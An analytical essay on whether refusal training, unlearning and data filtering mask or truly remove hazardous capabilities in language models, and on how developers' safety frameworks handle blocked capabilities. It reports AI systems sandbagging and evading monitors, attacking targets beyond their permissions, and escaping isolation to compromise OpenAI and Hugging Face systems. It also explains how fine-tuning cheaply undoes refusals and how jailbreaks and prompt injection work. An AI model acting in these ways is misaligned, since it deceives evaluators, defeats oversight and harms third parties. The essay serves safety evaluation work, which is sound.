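Refusal training teaches a model to withhold an answer, while *unlearning* is further training that aims to make it lose the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard for success, which is that the unlearned model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. A good test of the third premise is to fine-tune both models on the same new material. If the unlearned model recovers much more of the knowledge, the difference can't have come from that material.

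Another approach is to leave the answers out of the retraining data. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers had a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10 or 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest, a substantial part of which it recovered. Unless the model could infer these facts from the retraining data, they must have survived the unlearning. In *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biosecurity material regained some of it even when fine-tuned on harmless, general-purpose text, although recovery was stronger when the text was more similar to the unlearned material.

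Not every unlearned model recovers. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the unwanted images. With pictures of faces, the unlearned models relearned the forgotten feature more readily than the retrained ones, so they had probably kept part of it. With handwritten digits, they produced less of the forgotten digit than the retrained models did. Each result comes from a single run, but if the digit result holds, lost knowledge can't fully explain it, because the retrained models had never seen the digit at all. The unlearning must have done something else, such as adding an obstacle to relearning or damaging the model.

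Damage to a model's general behavior is common enough to make the evidence hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an attempt to restore hazardous knowledge to 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Models unlearned with two of the more precise methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining, while versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. Someone who looked only at recovery would have ranked the collapsed models safest and might have concluded that they had truly lost the knowledge.

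Removing a refusal can also damage the model's capabilities. If fine-tuning ruins a model's general ability, as the harshest attacks in TamperBench did, its useless answers about a virus are weak evidence about what it knew before. Useless answers after a removal are informative only if the model can still do other tasks of similar difficulty.

A model's performance before retraining also doesn't show how much of a capability it has kept. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two unlearning methods at points where the models did almost equally badly on the forgotten questions. After the same retraining, the model unlearned with one method recovered less than the other on questions left out of the retraining.

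### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced the opposite of a password-locked model, one they had good reason to think was ignorant. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first filtered the training data to remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on one version of a test of related biology.

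The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo earlier safeguards added after the main training.

An experiment with harmless text isolates the third premise better. For comparison, the researchers had protected some unfiltered models with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes hazardous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid this protection, and the models' scores on the hazardous subjects rose. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles didn't raise their scores. Since the articles weren't about the hazardous material, they could restore only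 knowledge already in the weights, and the filtered models apparently had very little knowledge of those subjects.

The filtered models also provide a real example of a mimic. The researchers had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write questions that would be hard for a non-expert but easy for one who could read the summary of a particular scientific paper, and used 1,000 of them as a test. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. This shows that they could find an answer in a technical text, but not that they knew the biology, any more than the dictionary shows that a model knows French. Finding answers in a text is a different capability, and it might matter if the model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can use the same search tool may not gain much from such a model.

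The researchers also trained the filtered models on false biology to make them even more ignorant, but this often raised their scores. The false documents can't have taught the models the true answers, and the filter had removed most of the text from which they could have learned them earlier. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at picking up clues in the questions. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scores 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25. So a model's score can rise after fine-tuning that adds no relevant facts, even if the model lacked the capability beforehand. The removal argument needs a test that the model can pass only by using the capability.

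Filtering also has to be thorough, because a model may still learn enough from half the data on a subject. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets and filtered out some hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as would be expected from its general ability.

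O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Filtering may therefore leave a model willing to help with a weapon but unable to, while refusal training typically leaves a model that can help but refuses.

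### Whether the cost of recovery can separate masked from absent

The experiments suggest a rough order:

| How the capability was blocked | What it took to get performance back |
|---|---|
| Password lock | Often one example for long answers; a few hundred for multiple choice |
| Refusal training | Small amounts of fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Usually several hundred steps or fewer, sometimes on harmless data |
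| Filtering before training | Still resistant after 10,000 steps on relevant text |

The rows come from different models, tests and ways of counting, so the table can't give an exact ratio. It may still seem to show that the capability is masked in the first three rows and absent in the rows below them.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more principled measure of cost. They ask how much usable information a model absorbs from its training data. Let ℓᵢ be the model's error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, *n* the number of examples, and *L* the average error of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length is

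> EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*.

EDL adds up how far the model's error on each training example exceeds its error at the end of training. The error is measured in bits, and it is smaller the more probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, starting with an error of 2 bits and finishing at 0.2. If one makes the whole improvement after three examples, its EDL is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits. If the other improves steadily throughout, its average error is 1.1 bits, which is 0.9 above its final error, so its EDL is 100 × 0.9, or 90 bits. The lower EDL means that the first model had much less to learn, even though both started and finished with the same error.

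Donoway and colleagues call the first pattern elicitation and the second teaching. They report that in elicitation, the information gained per example falls from the start, while in teaching it rises for a time as the model combines the parts of a new skill. They also turned a teaching task into an elicitation task by first teaching the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't just measure the amount of training.

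The contrast between elicitation and teaching also appears when researchers limit how many numbers in the model they can adjust. Above a certain amount of information per adjustable number, this kind of fine-tuning does worse than adjusting the whole model. Donoway and colleagues put that threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Teaching the relevant skill beforehand lowered the threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has the capability, a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of its best performance.

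*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. Anything else the improvement depended on was already in the other parameters. This limits how false the third premise can be, because the removal added no more information than that.

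But a short paragraph may contain all the information the model lacked. For example, a model might be able to give every step of a procedure except one temperature, which a single sentence could supply. Recovery would be easy, although the original model could not have completed the task. Easy recovery shows that the model was close to having the capability, and whether that is enough depends on how we have defined the capability.

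If an ability takes a lot of fine-tuning to recover, that doesn't clearly show the model lacked it, either. The small models that were locked from the beginning had their abilities as fully as the others did, but took several times as many examples to unlock. A developer could also make a model whose performance collapses under harmful fine-tuning. Restoring its ability might take more training than teaching a model that never had it, even though the first model was capable before the fine-tuning.

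For single facts, the difference in the amount of training needed can be small. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the code numbers of medical terms. Early in training, each pass through the data taught the model 21.1 percent of the codes it already had some hidden knowledge of, compared with 9.7 percent of the others. This gap reflects earlier knowledge, but differences in data or training method could easily hide a twofold effect.

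The kind of training doesn't settle whether a model gained a capability or already had it, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning can each teach a new capability or bring out an existing one, even though reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers. Donoway and colleagues' measure covers only learning from examples so far, and the value it gives depends on the training algorithm. They also warn that it measures how much the model's predictions improve, not how the model achieves the improvement.

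The amount of training or prompting needed to bring out a capability is therefore useful evidence of whether the model already had it, but no natural threshold separates a masked capability from an absent one. The extreme cases are clear. A model already had a complex skill if a sentence of harmless text restores it, and lacked the skill if it had read nothing on the subject and could learn it only from a library of papers.

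### If ideal conditions count, everything is capable

Without some limit on how much effort removing a refusal may take, the removal argument would attribute capabilities to models that lack them. Manley and Wasserman's example of the sheet of paper showed that if ideal conditions count, everything is disposed to do whatever it possibly could. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because a large network with random weights has no capabilities worth mentioning but would learn to help with weapons if given enough of the right training. If "would do it after suitable fine-tuning" were sufficient, the random network would already have that capability.

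Judging a model by its luckiest outputs leads to the same result. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any correct answer, so under ideal conditions it would pass every exam. They think it has almost no abilities, because it does nothing reliably.

A milder version of this affects real tests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a trained version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on professional hacking challenges, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. Someone searching public code for flaws at home could perhaps tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not. It is therefore hard to say whether the model "can" solve these challenges without saying how many attempts it gets.

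One reply is to state the conditions as part of the claim, as Kittle does with definitional circumstances. Turyn notes that an interior designer can truly say that a television is disposed to break when dropped, while a builder can truly say that it isn't, because they have different surroundings in mind. Similarly, a model might be capable of answering after fine-tuning on 100 examples and incapable without any fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to prompts, so it covers what ordinary users could get from a model but not what someone with access to the weights could easily get by fine-tuning.

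Stating the conditions makes a claim about capability precise, but every model is capable of everything under *some* conditions, so we also need a comparison. A glass counts as fragile because it breaks under blows that most objects survive, whereas conditions that would shatter a sheet of paper would shatter almost anything. We can compare a refusing model with a similar model that never learned the hazardous material. Suppose both score 25 percent on a test, and after the same fine-tuning the refusing model scores 75 percent and the comparison model 35. The fine-tuning itself seems to account for about 10 points of the refusing model's gain, and the other 40 are evidence of something it already had. A random network would not count as capable by this standard, because it has nothing that the comparison model lacks.

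The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could serve this purpose for other models of the same size and design. Doing the same for the largest commercial models would mean paying for the main training twice, with and without the hazardous material. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini was a cheaper substitute, but both models' training data included a good deal of biology, so the comparison could not show what either would have learned from the fine-tuning alone.

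## How developers and regulators attribute a blocked capability

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. The developer can test the finished model, which refuses hazardous requests, or a version that doesn't refuse. Testing the finished model is enough if refusal training removes a capability, but if the training only masks the capability, that test reveals little about how strong the safeguards need to be.

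Several large developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, which list dangerous capabilities and commit the company to precautions when a model reaches them. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat a capability as still present when a safeguard blocks it. They differ in how much guidance they give testers on drawing it out.

### Thresholds that ignore the safeguards

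Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Testers try to approximate everything that a determined attacker could get from the model. They use its most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be a separate variant. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

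OpenAI uses a Capabilities Report to describe what a model can do and a separate Safeguards Report to describe what will prevent misuse. In the framework's change log, it writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". That statement would make little sense if every successful safeguard removed the capability it blocked.

A Safeguards Report can rest on several kinds of claim about malicious users, and in each of them the model keeps its capability:

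| OpenAI's name for the claim | What is supposed to prevent harm | In the language of dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The model refuses, and jailbreaks don't get around the refusal | Something blocks the manifestation |
| Usage monitoring | People and software catch misuse before it does too much harm | The manifestation occurs, but its effects stay limited |
| Trust-based access | Only people who won't misuse the model can use it | Nobody supplies the stimulus |

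OpenAI's framework also lists claims about a model that might cause harm by itself. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, so the framework does allow for absent capabilities. It doesn't describe a model that refuses as lacking the capability.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to a new model.

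Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less explicit. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in December. One threshold covers "AI systems with the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. This ability must belong to something that keeps it while the product's classifiers are running, even though "AI system" could mean the whole product, including its filters. The policy lists the classifiers and access controls that Anthropic will maintain for systems covered by the threshold. If the classifiers removed the ability, the system would fall below the threshold as soon as Anthropic installed them, and the policy would no longer call for them.

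An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was clearer. It allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place, but the model still counted as having passed the threshold.

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months. This approach leaves more to the company's judgment than OpenAI's instructions do. For each threat, the report must also estimate the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, so the policy requires an assessment of both capability and remaining risk.

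Another of Anthropic's thresholds resembles the philosophers' conditional analysis of ability. It covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage "if directed toward this goal". A model with no inclination to sabotage can meet it.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework likewise defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. A model can therefore reach one of these levels even if its safeguards work well.

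The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, and to match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if they have one.

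### What "without safeguards" means in a system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

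OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and better at handling harmful requests safely. If refusal removed a capability, it would be odd for OpenAI to rate Astra more dangerous and more reliable at refusing. But the findings are about different bearers and different interferers:

| Finding | Bearer | Interferer | What it describes |
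|---|---|---|---|
| Astra meets the Critical threshold | The weights with tools and access | None, if testers follow the framework | A capability |
| Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol | The weights, without production classifiers | Refusal training | How well one blocker works |
| Classifiers make jailbreaks much harder | The deployed product | Refusal training and classifiers | How well the blockers work together |

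The tests in the second row leave out the safeguards that surround the model in the product, but the model still has its refusal training. OpenAI runs them this way to check that the model's own behavior is good enough. When a developer reports testing a model "without safeguards", readers therefore need to know which safeguards were missing. If only the classifiers were off, a low rate of harmful answers may be entirely due to refusal training.

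OpenAI tested that training with a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not have learned to resist them by training on that attacker's methods. In another test, attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts.

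A small difference in how often a model resists a single attack can become large over repeated attempts. The card gives exact rates for a related attack, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect a model. The model's resistance rate rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, a model with the lower rate would have about a 2 percent chance of resisting 100 in a row, and Astra would have about an 81 percent chance. Neither rate measures how much harm the model could do if an attack succeeded.

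OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when it receives a signal from outside the weights. The system can send this signal for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users can therefore ask the same weights the same question and get different responses. This difference probably doesn't mean that Astra knows less about computer security when a flagged user asks.

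Removing Fable's classifiers takes away one mask but leaves the refusal training in place. Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks some of those classifiers, but it isn't a helpful-only model. In Anthropic's tests, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. The system prompt on Anthropic's website further improved how it handled harmful requests. To test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, Anthropic used a helpful-only version.

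A helpful-only model has different weights from the released model, so its score does not directly measure the released model. OpenAI treats such a variant as a way to estimate what an attacker could get from the model it plans to deploy. The estimate is good if the two models differ only in whether they refuse. If refusal training also damaged the released model's knowledge, the helpful-only score will be too high. Any extra training used to make the variant could also raise or lower its score. For deciding how strong safeguards should be, an estimate that is somewhat too high is safer than one that is too low.

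Even after its refusals are removed, a model may *sandbag*, meaning that it deliberately does worse in a test than it could. Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Under the Preparedness Framework, testers should then find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Sandbagging makes low scores less trustworthy, but it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't get a higher rating by sandbagging.

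System cards also report propensities, which are easy to confuse with capabilities. After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. According to the system card *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorized target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's Critical rating suggests that it was capable of such attacks, and its score of zero on this test is not evidence that it wasn't.

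### The same weights behind an interface and in the open

Suppose a developer first offers a model through a website and later publishes the weights. The weights have the same capability in both releases, but the developer has much less control over what blocks it after publishing them.

On the website, the developer can add a filter, improve it when someone finds a weakness, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Refusal training comes with the weights, but fine-tuning can usually undo it cheaply. Only one person has to do this, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

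A simple formula shows how the two releases can carry very different risks. Let *N* be the number of people who would try to use the model for a certain kind of harm, *r* the fraction who get past everything that blocks it, and *s* the fraction of those people whom the model then successfully helps. The expected number of people who get dangerous help is

> *N* × *r* × *s*.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would try to use a blocked capability, and the unblocked weights would help half of those who reached them. If 0.2 percent get past the safeguards on the website, one person gets help. If 40 percent can run an altered copy of the open weights, 200 people do. The capability of the weights, *s*, is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from *r*, which describes the interferers.

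The developer of a closed model can make up for a high *s* by keeping *r* low. The developer of an open model has little control over *r*, so the main way to keep the risk low is to make sure *s* is low before publishing the weights. This is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before its release. OpenAI also counts publishing an existing model's weights, or letting customers fine-tune it, as changes that can require a new assessment. Even if the model is unchanged, the old reports may no longer describe what an attacker could do with it.

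Someone who steals a model's weights has nearly the same access as if the developer had released them openly. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers make a strong case that neither their products nor stolen weights will lead to catastrophic harm. Good classifiers help only with the risk from products. For the most dangerous capabilities, the recommendations also cover employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. OpenAI took similar precautions internally with Astra, including encrypting copies of the weights and monitoring every use of the model with tools.

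Anthropic's release of Mythos lies between the two. Trusted partners get a model with fewer masks, but Anthropic keeps the weights and can end a partner's access. In the formula, this mainly reduces *N*, because few people with access would want to misuse the model.

A claim that a model is low risk can therefore rest on a missing capability, a missing inclination or an effective interferer. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats these separately in its argument about misaligned models. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledges that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. If they are, the argument would have to rely more on the other two claims.

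### Whether to report what the product does

One could argue that developers should report only what the deployed system does. The public never uses the bare weights, and a high score from a helpful-only model may mislead people about what a chatbot will do for them. Harding and Sharadin do not take this position, since they identify the model with its core function, but some of their points support it. A test has *ecological validity* if it resembles the conditions in which people will actually use the ability. If a model will mostly judge reviews of romantic comedies, for example, the test should include many such reviews. By this standard, a test without the product's filters is a poor measure of what the product can do.

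Harding and Sharadin also separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that can't create it alone. If a perfect filter were in place, the model could be capable of creating the software even though users couldn't get it to do so. The claim about users is the important one for judging how much danger the public faces today.

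Voudouris and colleagues give a different reason to be wary of results from extreme tests. Testers who search for prompts that provoke bad behavior sample a very small and unusual set of conditions, so a striking failure doesn't show whether the model would behave that way reliably or only after contrived provocation. This objection applies most clearly to propensities, because provoking a model can change what it is inclined to do. It is weaker for capabilities. If a model writes a correct and complete procedure that wasn't in the prompt, the strangeness of the request matters less.

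The main problem with reporting only the deployed system's behavior is that it depends on safeguards that can change or fail. Two products with the same near-zero rate of dangerous answers may need very different levels of security, because a new jailbreak might make only one of them dangerous. OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of looking beyond the deployed system's behavior, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also depend on doing so.

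The unblocked result also remains useful for longer. If a company replaces a classifier, it has to measure the deployed system again, but the old result for the weights still holds. The unblocked result can't replace a measurement of the product, though, because it doesn't measure how often the filter fails. A reader who saw only that result would overestimate the danger of a product with strong safeguards. There is a good case for publishing both, provided the developer states clearly what it tested in each case.

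Testing a model with reduced safeguards can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. This is a strong reason to look for ways to estimate a hazardous capability without making the model use it.

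### Estimating a capability from harmless tasks

Voudouris and colleagues propose extrapolating from harmless tasks, which would avoid much of this danger. An evaluator first decides what makes the hazardous task difficult. For a cyberattack, Voudouris and colleagues suggest how complex the chain of steps is, how new the weakness is and how much specialist knowledge the attack needs. The evaluator then varies these features in harmless tasks and measures how the model's success rate changes.

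For a simplified example, suppose that the difficulty of a laboratory procedure depends only on *d*, the number of steps that build on one another. A model's results on harmless procedures might fit the curve

> *p*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − 12)/3)),

where *p* is the chance of a fully correct plan. The model succeeds 88 percent of the time with 6 steps and 50 percent with 12. If a hazardous procedure has 18 steps, the curve predicts a success rate of about 12 percent, although nobody has asked the model for that procedure.

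The harmless tasks have to be hard enough for the model to fail some of them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for security flaws, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. A perfect score shows that the model is very capable, but not how hard a task must be before it starts to fail. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to find that point so that they can compare models and predict performance beyond the range they have tested.

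The method doesn't require knowing how the model produces its answers. It also doesn't require a helpful-only version of the model, because a well-designed harmless task shouldn't trigger a refusal. But safeguards can be broad enough to block harmless tasks, as Fable 5's original biology classifiers were.

The extrapolation can go wrong if a model has a gap in its knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. An evaluator who predicted those models' knowledge of hazardous biology from their results in other subjects would have greatly overestimated it. The method works best for capabilities that depend on general skills, such as planning and finding errors, and poorly for those that depend on a few facts the model may not have learned, since no harmless task requires those facts.

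Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation still lacks good theories of what makes tasks difficult for models. They compare this to the early history of thermometers, when people had to discover which physical quantities reliably tracked heat. For now, extrapolation could help evaluators decide which models need a more dangerous test, but it isn't reliable enough to show that a model's weights are safe to release.

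OpenAI infers whether a model has a dangerous capability partly from automated tests that stand in for dangerous real-world tasks. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. These tests are indirect evidence, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a novice carry it out. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can ask experts to examine the model or run laboratory studies with people.

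### Stating a blocked capability

"The model can help with biological weapons" and "the model refuses to help with biological weapons" are both too short to be useful. Neither identifies the bearer, and the second leaves open whether there is any capability for the refusal to block. A fuller statement would specify the task and the tools, say what blocks the capability in the product, and give the cost of removing it. It would also include a comparison with a model that never learned the material, so that readers could judge how much the removal itself had taught. For an imaginary model with invented results, it might read:

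> The weights of Model K, used with a web browser, can give a novice complete and correct answers about a defined set of hazardous laboratory tasks. A helpful-only version answered 62 of 100 test questions correctly in October 2026, and the developer treats this as a lower bound. In the public product, refusal training and an output filter block nearly all such answers. Outside testers got 3 useful answers in 40,000 attempts. The filter does not protect a stolen or published copy of the weights. Someone with a copy could remove the refusals by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, for less than $50 of computing. When both were fine-tuned this way, the released model answered 58 of the 100 questions correctly and a similar model that had never learned the material answered 9.
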